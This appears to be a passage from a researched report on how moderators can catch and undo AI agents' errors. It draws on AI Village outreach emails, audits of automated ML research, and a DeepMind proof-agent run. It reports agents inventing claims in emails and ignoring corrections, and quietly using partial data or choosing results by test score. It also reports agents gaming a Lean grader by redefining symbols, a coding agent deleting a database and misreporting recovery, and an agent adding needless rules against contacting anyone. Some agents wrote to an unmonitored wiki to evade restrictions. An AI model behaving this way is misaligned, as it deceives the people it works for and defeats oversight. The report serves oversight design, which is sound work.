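|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | about 300 attempted, a few dozen delivered | most contained false claims |
| GPT-5 | 7 | repeated the Heifer claim and invented endorsements |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | truthful |
| o3 | none | |

Tekofsky gives only a combined figure for the four Claude models. Gemini has the best record of the models that wrote emails, but seven emails are too few to conclude much from, since some of the Claude agents also started out accurately. Most of the Claude emails reached nobody because the agents had also invented the addresses.

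Tekofsky found no intention to deceive behind these emails, so software that searched the agents' reasoning for one would have missed them. When Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers, it wrote in its reasoning only that they would "demonstrate relevance". The project later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it.

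The agents could still email anyone after Tekofsky's findings appeared on 21 November. A month later, staff asked them to do random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of thank-you notes to programmers and teachers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that they changed course after some recipients complained.

One note went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who was furious. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the sequence from the Village's logs. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 announced in the chat that it had found Pike's address in public code records. It posted two more updates saying that the email was still unsent, then reported success at 18:43, after checking that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. It reported no check on whether Pike would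 want the email. A moderator reading the chat would have had about six minutes to stop the email.

The next day, staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Binksmith acknowledged in a reply to Willison that staff probably should have done so two months earlier, during the poverty goal.

### Why telling the agents was not enough

A person needed no technical knowledge to catch most of these errors. Anyone could have opened the mailing list and seen that it was empty, or read Heifer's replies and found two refusals. Sonnet 4.5 told the owner of a gaming channel that it had followed the channel "for years", although it had joined the Village only that autumn. The agents often checked claims against their notes and one another's messages, where the errors had already spread, but an outsider could check them against the original file or email.

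Getting the agents to accept a correction was harder. An agent weighs an instruction in the chat against everything in its memory file, and may lose the instruction when it next rewrites the file. But forgetting can't fully explain what happened during the week of the debates, because Opus 4.1 was still citing Binksmith's view of the bugs on the last day.

Sometimes the agents remembered the correction and rejected it. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting. Their logs were evidence only that they had searched. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official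 pronouncements".

Some distrust was reasonable while the chat was open, because viewers also fed the agents false information. During the merchandise contest, for example, the agents fell for a campaign about surging squirrel stocks. An agent that believed every human correction would have been easy to mislead, so staff need a channel that the agents can recognise and only staff can use.

The wording of an instruction may also matter. After weeks of failed attempts to find a venue for the story event, Binksmith told the agents to forget venues and permits and just pick a public park, and o3 chose one immediately. They could do this in a single step, whereas following the message about bugs meant doubting what they thought they had seen while their memories still held the old bug reports.

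A moderator who wanted to end the mailing list search quickly could have paused the agents, deleted the empty file and corrected all four memory files before letting them continue. The Village's staff usually hold back because they want to see what the agents do, so the four days the search lasted are weak evidence of how fast a determined moderator could have ended it. Staff do sometimes take stronger action, and they eventually removed o3 after it had spread invented information for months.

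### What can be undone

The bug trackers are easy to undo. Staff can delete them or leave them unread, and little harm remains beyond the lost time, provided the agents' memories no longer lead them to resume the same work. The mailing list was harder to undo because it had spread to several files, but all of them were on systems the project controlled.

An email is different because the recipient has a copy. The sender can write again to correct a false claim, but that takes up more of the recipient's time, and the recipient may already have passed the claim on. Pike's complaint was about receiving the email at all, not about a false claim in it, so a second email would hardly have helped.

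Deleting a database can be easier to reverse than sending a thank-you note, even though it looks far more serious. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin without permission. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion, as IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports. Replit has since made the agent consult the company's documentation before it answers such questions. A moderator should check for backups before believing an agent that says there are none.

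Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends mostly on where its effects end up and whether someone has kept an earlier copy. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse. A single job can include both kinds of action. If Replit's agent had also emailed Lemkin's customers, restoring the database would not have recalled the emails.

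A delay can keep an action reversible for longer. The consultant CJ Combs set up a temporary store for a cleaning company's new records, so that an employee can undo mistakes. Outgoing email could be held in the same way. Three hundred emails in two weeks is about 30 per working day, so a person could check each one for a minute in half an hour a day.

Agents in the Village must now get staff approval before they contact a stranger. They submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AI agents outside the Village. The rule still depends on the agents following it. As Willison points out, taking away an agent's Google account would not be enough, because an agent with a web browser could open another email account.

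### Newer models in the Village

By the end of 2025 the agents were more truthful and stayed on task longer. In Tekofsky's review, o3 had often invented resources or abandoned its goals for spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 had done neither. In June 2026 a team organising a similar event attracted 15 people within a week, whereas the 2025 team took more than a month to attract 23. Some habits lasted, though. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* reports that agents in a second chat room produced 253 web pages documenting a three-hour event minute by minute.

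An agent can still turn a harmless note into a false belief when it condenses its memory. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro listed some online discussions to avoid because the agents in them kept repeating themselves. When it shortened its memory file, it rewrote the note as a warning that these discussions could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

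Good records don't always settle a dispute either. Kozobarich describes a game with secret saboteurs in which Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it. Other agents began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

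Agents can also talk one another out of a false belief. By mid-2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that a hostile adversary was working through its computer, and staff asked the other agents to help. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, questioned its evidence and persuaded it to leave its firewall alone. *Saving Gemini* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Gemini accepted after nine minutes that nothing was attacking it, and that the correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini still blamed bugs for its misclicks, however, and this is one case in which people chose the problem and asked the agents to intervene.

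In August 2026 AI Village reported that it was still hard to predict when agents would resist bad ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek-V3.2 pushed a fictional performance measure on Gemini. But when GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification for a leader that the agents were going to train, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed at once and expanded it.

The newest OpenAI agents in that report, running on GPT-5.6, had become more cautious about contacting anyone than their instructions required. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with self-imposed rules against messaging or bothering anyone, even though its goal at the time was to contact other AI agents.

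## Automated machine-learning research: errors visible only in the code and logs

In the AI Village, anyone could refute a false claim by opening the original email or file. When agents do machine-learning research, the evidence is a folder of programs, result files and logs, often from dozens of experiments. Errors in that folder may not be visible in the finished paper.

### Planted tests for two AI scientists

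Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 are open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a written paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested both for four kinds of bad practice. Shah presented the audit at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

The audit used an invented task so that the models could not have seen it in training. A program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a row of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The data had the usual three parts: a training set that the program learns from, a validation set that researchers use to choose between versions of the program, and a test set that they are supposed to use only once, at the end.

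To test whether the systems peeked at the test set, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of its labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system peeked. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a dataset of its own, and three of those runs scored 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it. In one case, the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. This looks more like a shortcut than an attempt to deceive, but it would still mislead a reader of the paper.

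Luo and colleagues also tested how a system chooses which experiment to report. They took five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and swapped their test scores so that the best one on the training and validation data had the worst test score. If a system chose properly, the swap would not change its choice.

| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, before and after the swap | The AI Scientist v2, before and after the swap |
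|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5%, then 43.5% | 82%, then 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1%, then 10% | 0%, then 49% |

Choosing the method with the best test score inflates results even when every score is genuine. Suppose ten useless methods each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Each will get about 50 right on average, but the best of the ten will typically get about 58. If a paper reports only that method, the score will be accurate but the conclusion that the method works will be false. Readers can detect the error only if they have a record of the other nine.

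The remaining tests found careless choices rather than cheating. Asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores and 18% when it couldn't. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally good measures of accuracy, neither system consistently reported the more flattering one, but The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with its own measures.

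### What a reviewer gains from the logs

Luo and colleagues then measured how much easier these flaws are to detect with the logs and code. The reviewer was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results don't directly measure what human reviewers would catch. For each flaw, the model judged 200 projects, half of them flawed, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | With logs and code |
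|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misuse of accuracy measures | 49% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% |

With only the paper, the reviewer performed at about chance. The improvement for data leaks may be smaller in practice, because the systems had not leaked data on their own, and Luo and colleagues had to insert that flaw by hand and alter the logs to match.

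Even with access to all the material, the reviewer caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, then in a batch of 1,000 it would flag 78 of the 100 flawed projects and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its flags would be false. It can help a moderator decide where to look, but it shouldn't retract anything by itself.

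*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 117 papers written by three newer agents. An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave a representative mix of human submissions to a leading conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its files and found reported results that didn't match the files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code.

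Codex kept the most faithful records, but many of its experiments were too small to show much. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Newer agents still make errors of this kind. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed an integrity audit by an AI judge. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 11 times out of 15, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 passed four times, and six of the nine agents never passed.

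GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed twice as many as Astra had but ranked the companies in the same order. The pass rate therefore depends a good deal on the judge, and a moderator shouldn't treat one model's verdict as an objective measurement.

People traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. A simple check that searches the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

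Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better check, which uses no AI model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper, then compares the words around the number with the label on each entry. It repeats the comparison for ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number (0.4573 or 0.4593 instead of 0.4583, for example), and calculates

p = (1 + the number of decoys that match at least as well) / 11

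A number passes if the words match well enough and p is at most 0.1. If no decoy does as well as the real number, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy does as well, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails.

One submission's paper reported an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, so the check rejected the result. Human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

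Of the 85 numbers the check passed, people could trace 78 to the right source. But it passed only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable. A moderator who retracted every number that failed would therefore discard more good numbers than bad, so a failure is a reason for a person to look at the number. An AI model given the same evidence accepted more of the good numbers than the check did, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

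### Why errors of method pass automatic checks

An automatic check can test only conditions that somebody has written down. Suppose an agent trains a model on a tenth of the data because this is faster. The usual checks all pass: the code runs without errors, the score is in the right file, and the code does what the paper describes, as long as the paper doesn't mention the size of the dataset. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which tests whether agents' papers agree with their code, acknowledges that the two can agree perfectly even when the experiment's design is flawed or the conclusion is wrong.

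Luo and colleagues could spot impossible scores because they had reversed the labels themselves and knew the highest score a program could legitimately reach. In ordinary research, nobody knows that limit. Mathematics is easier to check because a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules, but no such rules can establish that an experiment suits its question.

Checks are still useful for what they can test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The false claims stopped only when the software around the agent enforced the verification.

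Poor judgement about research direction is harder to catch. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 in model use for each question. They did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

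One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that one agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. That conclusion would not follow even if the experiments had been recorded perfectly. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. According to the run histories in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and ended up with their least ambitious ideas.

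The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and the AI reviews contained many of the same objections as the human ones. But the serious objections were mixed in with dozens of minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, never by starting again.

A moderator could have used those reviews as a warning. For example, the software could pause the work after three rejections for the same fundamental reason and ask a person whether to restart it. It is less clear that AI reviewers could make that decision themselves, because both papers were bad and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

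Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the problem was not limited to one model.

### The cost of inspecting the process

The obvious remedy for errors hidden by the finished paper is to let people inspect the work while it is being done. Sivaraman et al. (2026) propose building AI data analysis around intermediate products that people can check and use to steer what comes next. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) already lets a person pause a research agent, edit its plan or code, compare versions of a file and return to an earlier one. But Yang and Weng tested it with nobody intervening, so they don't know how much the controls help, and they acknowledge that constant monitoring is demanding.

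He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, measured some of that effort. Thirteen people from one industrial research lab repaired faulty plans that agent teams would use to answer simple questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Participants saw each plan as a diagram of steps and could read each step's instructions, inputs, outputs and log, including any search queries or code. They could rewrite a step, give it to another agent, change what it depended on or run it alone. They could also ask a model to revise the whole plan.

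Each participant used this basic version for four questions and a version with extra tools for another four. The extra tools let them revise just part of a plan or split and merge steps automatically.

| Average | Basic version | With extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Editing actions | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of written instructions (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Mental effort of direct editing (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
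| Correct final answers | 71% | 63.5% |

The extra tools made the work feel easier but did not improve the answers. With only 13 people, the difference in correct answers is too small to show that the tools did harm.

Nobody in the study checked only the final output, so we can't tell from it how much more effort reviewing the process takes. Eight minutes is a lot for the Harry Potter question, where a person could look up the answer instead. But a person reviewing new research usually has no answer to look up, and the evidence from logs and code suggests that reading only the paper would be faster mainly because the reviewer would miss the errors.

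Participants also checked less as they got tired. Ten of the 13 preferred to go through a plan before running it, but later in their sessions, which lasted 70 to 171 minutes, many accepted plausible results without checking them. They rated their trust in the automatic tools at 5.5 out of 7, whereas beforehand they had rated their trust in language models generally at 3.6. Because the two questions were different, this only suggests that their trust rose.

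A research project that runs for days or weeks leaves much more time for attention to slip. *Human Guided Agentic Research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers already struggle to manage a handful of agents and fail to notice reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. A moderator with an hour should probably start with the code that loads the data and picks which result to report. This code is short compared with the full log, and Luo and colleagues found undisclosed datasets in the data-loading code and a bias towards high test scores in the result-selection code.

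### What agents must leave behind

To decide whether to retract a line of research, a moderator needs a record of every run, including failed and abandoned ones. For each run, the record should give the version of the code, the settings, the data actually used and any machine faults. It should also show when the agents looked at the test set, which run produced each number in the paper, and which later results depend on that number.

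The software that runs the experiments should write this record, because agents leave things out. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists concealed failures and ignored counterevidence among research agents' faults. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the reviewers could read the agents' files but not change them. The same rule would be sensible for the agents' access to the log.

A complete technical record may not be enough to show why an experiment was run. Li and Kesselman (2026), in *Reproducibility Beyond Artifacts*, followed a clinical machine-learning project for 19 months. Its system could trace data and models thoroughly, but the people involved still struggled to work out what earlier experiments had been meant to show. Before each experiment, agents should therefore write down what question it is meant to answer and what result would make them give up the idea. If they write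 the reason afterwards, they can fit it to the result.

Other agents can help search a record like this. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists used audit agents to find the code behind a claim and reproduce results. The agents also helped keep test data out of training and detect forbidden downloads. The right response to a fault depends on its type, and many faults don't require abandoning the whole line of work.

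| What the record reveals | What the moderator should do |
|---|---|
| A number came from the wrong run | replace it, then recheck the conclusions that used it |
| A machine crashed during the experiment | run it again before judging the idea |
| The agent used invented data or only part of the real data | retract the result and repeat the experiment on the full data |
| The agent chose the result by its test score | retract the score and test the method on new data |
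| The agent dropped an idea after one weak experiment | restart from before that decision, with a better experiment |
| A result that would have ended the work appeared, but the agents continued | stop the line of work and suspend everything built on it |

A result chosen by its test score needs to be retested on new data, because running the same test again would give the same inflated score. If the team has no unused data, the moderator may have to leave the result retracted even though the method could be sound.

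## One hundred proof-writing agents with no one watching

Proof checkers avoid many of the difficulties of judging machine-learning experiments, but only if they test the right statement. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, agents found a way to change the statements they were supposed to prove, and produced false solutions to 34 problems in 27 minutes. Almost a quarter of the agents objected, and some of them complained to the organisers, but nobody was reading the complaints.

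Paglieri and five colleagues described the run in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). They wanted to see how a large group of agents would work together, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, and had not set out to study cheating.

### The set-up

All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions. Each had its own isolated workspace and a randomly assigned speciality, such as number theory or algebra. The researchers told the agents they were peers at a scientific conference, tbreak reports.

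The agents' task was to prove 71 statements written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The statements ranged from easy exercises through classical theorems to unsolved questions. One of the unsolved questions is whether the square of a prime ever divides a Fermat number (a number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1).

The agents could post on a public message board and send one another private messages. A shared library automatically published every proof the grader accepted. The agents could also report bugs and grievances through a private channel that they believed led to the organisers, but the researchers read those messages only after the run.

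The instructions told the agents to cooperate and banned cheating. They warned that any attempt to get around the checks would be detected and earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this. The grader searched each file for forbidden commands, compared the text of the problem with the original, and had Lean check the proof. An agent could get past it by redefining the symbols in a problem, so that Lean checked a trivial statement while the text stayed the same.

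### From 11:18 to 12:43

The run started at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and discovered the flaw. It saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

The method then spread mostly through the library, where agents looking for proof techniques found the false proofs, figured out how they worked and copied the method into their own reference files. Some also shared it in private messages. By 12:43 the grader had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems. The problems included the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939, and many of the solutions were a single line of code, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

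Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' division of the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | ignored the ban and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

So 14 agents were enough to take every remaining problem. The overall share of cheats understates how tempting the trick was, because most agents never learned of it. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) used it. A case study can't show that the published examples caused the cheating, but controlled experiments by Vaid suggest they did. In Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94% of coding agents broke a rule after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate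 work.

The timeline comes from the first run that Paglieri and colleagues documented. They report that the agents also split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers in other, independent runs, which makes it more likely that the same thing would happen again in this set-up. The repeats are much weaker evidence about a team running on another model, or one whose members don't compete for credit.

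### Why locking the problems rewarded cheating

When the grader accepted a solution, it permanently locked the problem, and the first agent to submit got the credit. An agent halfway through a genuine proof could therefore lose the credit to another agent that had spent a minute on a false proof.

During the 27 minutes, the grader accepted a false proof about every 48 seconds. If the cheats chose problems at random and worked at a steady pace, they would close about 13 problems in the ten minutes that we assume an honest agent needed for a proof. An honest agent that started when 34 problems were open would have a 63% chance of finishing while its problem was still open. With 17 open at the start, the chance would be 26%, and with 12, no problems would be left by the time it finished. The real odds were probably worse, because the remaining problems were mostly the hard ones, and some had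 no known proof.

Agents that cheated risked getting no credit. Prover-mu took that threat seriously until it saw other agents' false proofs enter the library without consequences. It then decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff" and started cheating too. Prover-nu tried to compete with honest proofs, but turned to cheating after repeatedly losing problems to agents that cheated. Prover-zeta noted an ethical dilemma in its log and then cheated faster as the problems ran out.

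These agents were right about what the system rewarded. An unenforced threat can be worse than no threat, because each unpunished violation is evidence that the other rules won't be enforced either.

Locking also made the false results harder to correct, because agents could not submit a genuine proof once a false one had closed the problem. If the grader had kept accepting proofs after the first, honest agents could have continued, and two very different proofs of the same statement might have drawn attention to the false one. The exploiters would probably still have cheated, since they had ignored the ban before the race became desperate, but the converts would have had less reason to join them.

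### What the objectors tried

In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) describes how prover-beta lost a difficult problem, looked up the winning proof in the library and found the redefined symbols. It warned three other agents privately and filed bug reports to demand disqualifications. When nothing happened, it wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until the organisers restored integrity.

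Prover-rho built a test file and confirmed that the grader's checks would accept a false proof, but did not submit it. It reported the fault, warned the others on the public board, saved a description of it in its memory and left the simulation. Prover-phi recognised that the proofs were absurd and asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems to see whether agents would cheat.

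Several objectors, and even some converts, proposed a way to repair the grader. It would check the code after Lean had interpreted it, to see whether a symbol had changed meaning, and then compare the final theorem with the original statement in an isolated environment. This was better than extending the list of forbidden commands, because it would also catch other ways of changing a statement.

None of this stopped the cheating. The objectors had correctly identified the fault and knew how to fix it, but they could only send messages. They could not formally dispute a proof, remove it from the library, reopen a problem or penalise another agent. A boycott made things slightly worse, because it removed an honest agent from the competition and left the library unchanged.

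Public warnings may have helped the agents that read them. In Vaid's experiments, according to Newsroom America, warnings from rule-abiding agents limited the spread of cheating. In the DeepMind run, warnings had little time to work. When prover-rho posted its warning, it wrote that all the problems had already been solved with the trick, so that message probably came too late to prevent any of those solutions.

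### Signals that could have halted the run

Software could have noticed that something was wrong without understanding any of the mathematics, though some signals are much better than others.

The speed of the agents' work is a surprisingly poor warning sign. They solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes, or one every 92 seconds, and then "solved" the rest at one every 48 seconds. That is less than twice as fast, and a team might well speed up that much after an honest discovery. The speedup is suspicious only when considered alongside the difficulty of the problems, because a team that has finished the easy ones should slow down.

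| Signal | What the software could do | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faster solving | warn a person | a useful new technique has the same effect |
| A one-line proof of a famous problem | hold the proof for review | a short proof can be genuine |
| The same unusual code in many accepted files | pause publication | the library exists so that agents can share techniques |
| Words such as "hack" or "cheating" in agents' notes | pause and show the notes to a person | objectors use the same words |
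| Several complaints about one fault | pause and show the complaints to a person | copies of one model can share a mistake |
| An accepted proof of a false statement | halt the run | it hardly can |

The agents' notes would have been unusually informative to a moderator. Prover-theta called its discovery a "hack", and another agent that had adopted it wrote about the need to speed up its cheating. The AI Village agents that made up claims in emails rarely left such clues.

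For the last signal, someone has to hide a few statements known to be false among the real problems before the run. If the grader accepts a proof of any of them, it is broken, and the software can halt the run without asking anyone. The reversed labels in Luo and colleagues' audit served a similar purpose. A participant in an archived Lean community chat about training AI provers suggested planting such "canaries" because a model that explores enough will find any flaw that helps it pass.

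It is possible to estimate how quickly this would have worked. If the cheats take n real problems and k false ones in random order, they reach the first false one, on average, at submission number

(n + k + 1) / (k + 1)

With 34 real problems and one false one, that is the 18th submission, about 14 minutes after the discovery. With three false ones, it falls between the ninth and tenth submissions, or seven and a half minutes after the discovery. The false statements would have to look like the real ones, since agents as suspicious as prover-phi might avoid obvious traps. Honest agents would also waste time on them.

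### If someone had read the complaints

A person reading the complaints channel would not have needed to be a mathematician to see that the run should not continue, and five minutes would probably have been enough. The complaints described the fault, prover-rho had a file that demonstrated it, and the library contained implausibly short proofs of famous problems.

The person wouldn't have had to be sure before pausing the agents, either. Pausing 100 agents for five minutes uses up about eight hours of agent time in total, and they can then resume where they left off, so it makes sense to pause first and then look. The first things to freeze would be the grader's acceptances and the library, since together they locked the problems and spread the method, followed by the private messages.

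How much this would have saved depends on when the first useful complaint arrived. If false solutions appeared at a steady pace, a halt ten minutes after the discovery would have left 13 false solutions and 21 open problems, and a halt after 20 minutes would have left 25 and nine. The cheating probably sped up as more agents learned the trick, in which case an early halt would have prevented even more. Somebody who checked the channel once an hour could easily have missed the whole episode, so a complaint has to trigger an alert to be useful as an alarm.

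A public ruling might also have changed some agents' behaviour. Prover-mu decided that the threat was a bluff because nobody had acted on it. If the organisers had removed the first false proof and announced the removal on the board, that reasoning would no longer have held. The exploiters might not have cared, in which case the moderator would have had to suspend them.

Agents complain about all sorts of things, which is a good objection to using complaints as an alarm. A rule that halted work at every complaint would have constantly stopped the AI Village agents that reported their own misclicks as bugs. Prover-rho's complaint was different because anybody could run its test and get the same result. Complaints should therefore come with a demonstration where possible. Software can rerun the demonstration in isolation, pause the team if it works, and pass all other complaints to a person.

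A lack of complaints would not have been reassuring, because sixty-two of the agents never noticed anything wrong. A team made up entirely of such agents would have sent no complaints while its library filled with false proofs.

### What would have to be retracted

The false results are the easiest part to fix. A repaired grader could recheck all 71 accepted proofs and reject the 34 false ones. The recheck should include the first 37, which the researchers count as correct, because the flaw was there from the beginning. The moderator would then withdraw the credit for the false proofs, remove them from the library and reopen the problems.

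The method is harder to remove because it spread separately from the results. An agent could read a false proof of one problem and use the trick on an unrelated one, without either proof depending on the other. To trace the method, the moderator would need to know which agents had opened which library files and what they then wrote down or sent to others.

Honest agents' notes would also contain copies. Prover-rho had recorded the flaw in its memory to report it, and others had discussed it in their warnings. Deleting every mention would also destroy the evidence. The moderator could archive these notes where the agents can't read them and replace them with a short statement that the proofs were invalid and the grader has been repaired.

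The simplest restart would return everything to its state at 12:15, before the discovery. That would remove the trick from every agent's memory, but the 62 unaware agents would lose 27 minutes of honest work each, or about 28 hours of agent time. A better restart would keep their partial proofs, after searching them for the trick, and reset only the agents that had come across it. In either case the grader has to be repaired first, because an agent could find the flaw again.

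All of this was possible because nothing had left the simulation, unlike the emails from the AI Village.

### Repairing the grader or governing the team

Paglieri and colleagues argue that the agents knew the rules and many wanted to uphold them, but the system gave them no means of doing so. They reject the explanation that DeepMind had a bad grader and should have fixed it, because they see repairing checkers as a cat-and-mouse game in which the cheats are faster and more persistent.

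They base their alternative on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. The library is also a shared resource, and a false proof harms everyone who uses it. Ostrom found that lasting communities tend to have ways to settle disputes, penalties that grow with repeated offences, and rules that members help to make. In a team of agents, an agent might lose its credit after a first false proof, its right to publish after a second, and its place in the team after a third.

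Paglieri and colleagues also want to keep the communication channels open. The library that spread the trick also let prover-beta discover it. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes the researchers' warning that agents deprived of legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. There is some evidence for this. Clark describes agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were only supposed to read the web but found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They left 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

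The simpler reading is still more convincing for this particular failure. A grader that compared the final theorem with the original would have rejected prover-theta's first false proof, so there would have been nothing to copy, punish or retract. The objectors asked for this fix. The run also cannot show that sanctions would have worked, because the agents had none to use.

Sanctions could also go wrong. If all 100 agents had voted on whether to remove the false proofs, the 62 that knew nothing about them would have decided the outcome. A vote among only those who had noticed would presumably have gone 24 to 14 for the honest side, but that margin is uncomfortably small, and another model might have produced a different split. In a race for credit, agents would also have a reason to challenge their competitors' genuine proofs. Anthropic has found that agents work together well when they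 treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but currently stumble as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy, so they may struggle to run a court together.

The argument for rules inside the team is stronger where no complete check exists, as in most machine-learning research, or where a check has an undiscovered flaw. Agents already read one another's work and can spot a fault long before a person does. They could safely have a limited power to suspend results. An agent that demonstrated a fault could freeze the disputed proof and keep the problem open while a person or a stronger checker decided whether to delete the proof and penalise its author. If the complaint was wrong, the proof would return to the library after a short delay.

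## Whether retracting a result undoes its influence

A repaired grader could have removed all 34 false proofs from DeepMind's library, but 38 agents had already learned of the trick behind them. A moderator therefore needs to know how much influence a result keeps after it is retracted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design, sample size and analysis in advance. An agent here is one model session that handed in work, and each session is counted again in each round.

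### One faulty test and a shared record

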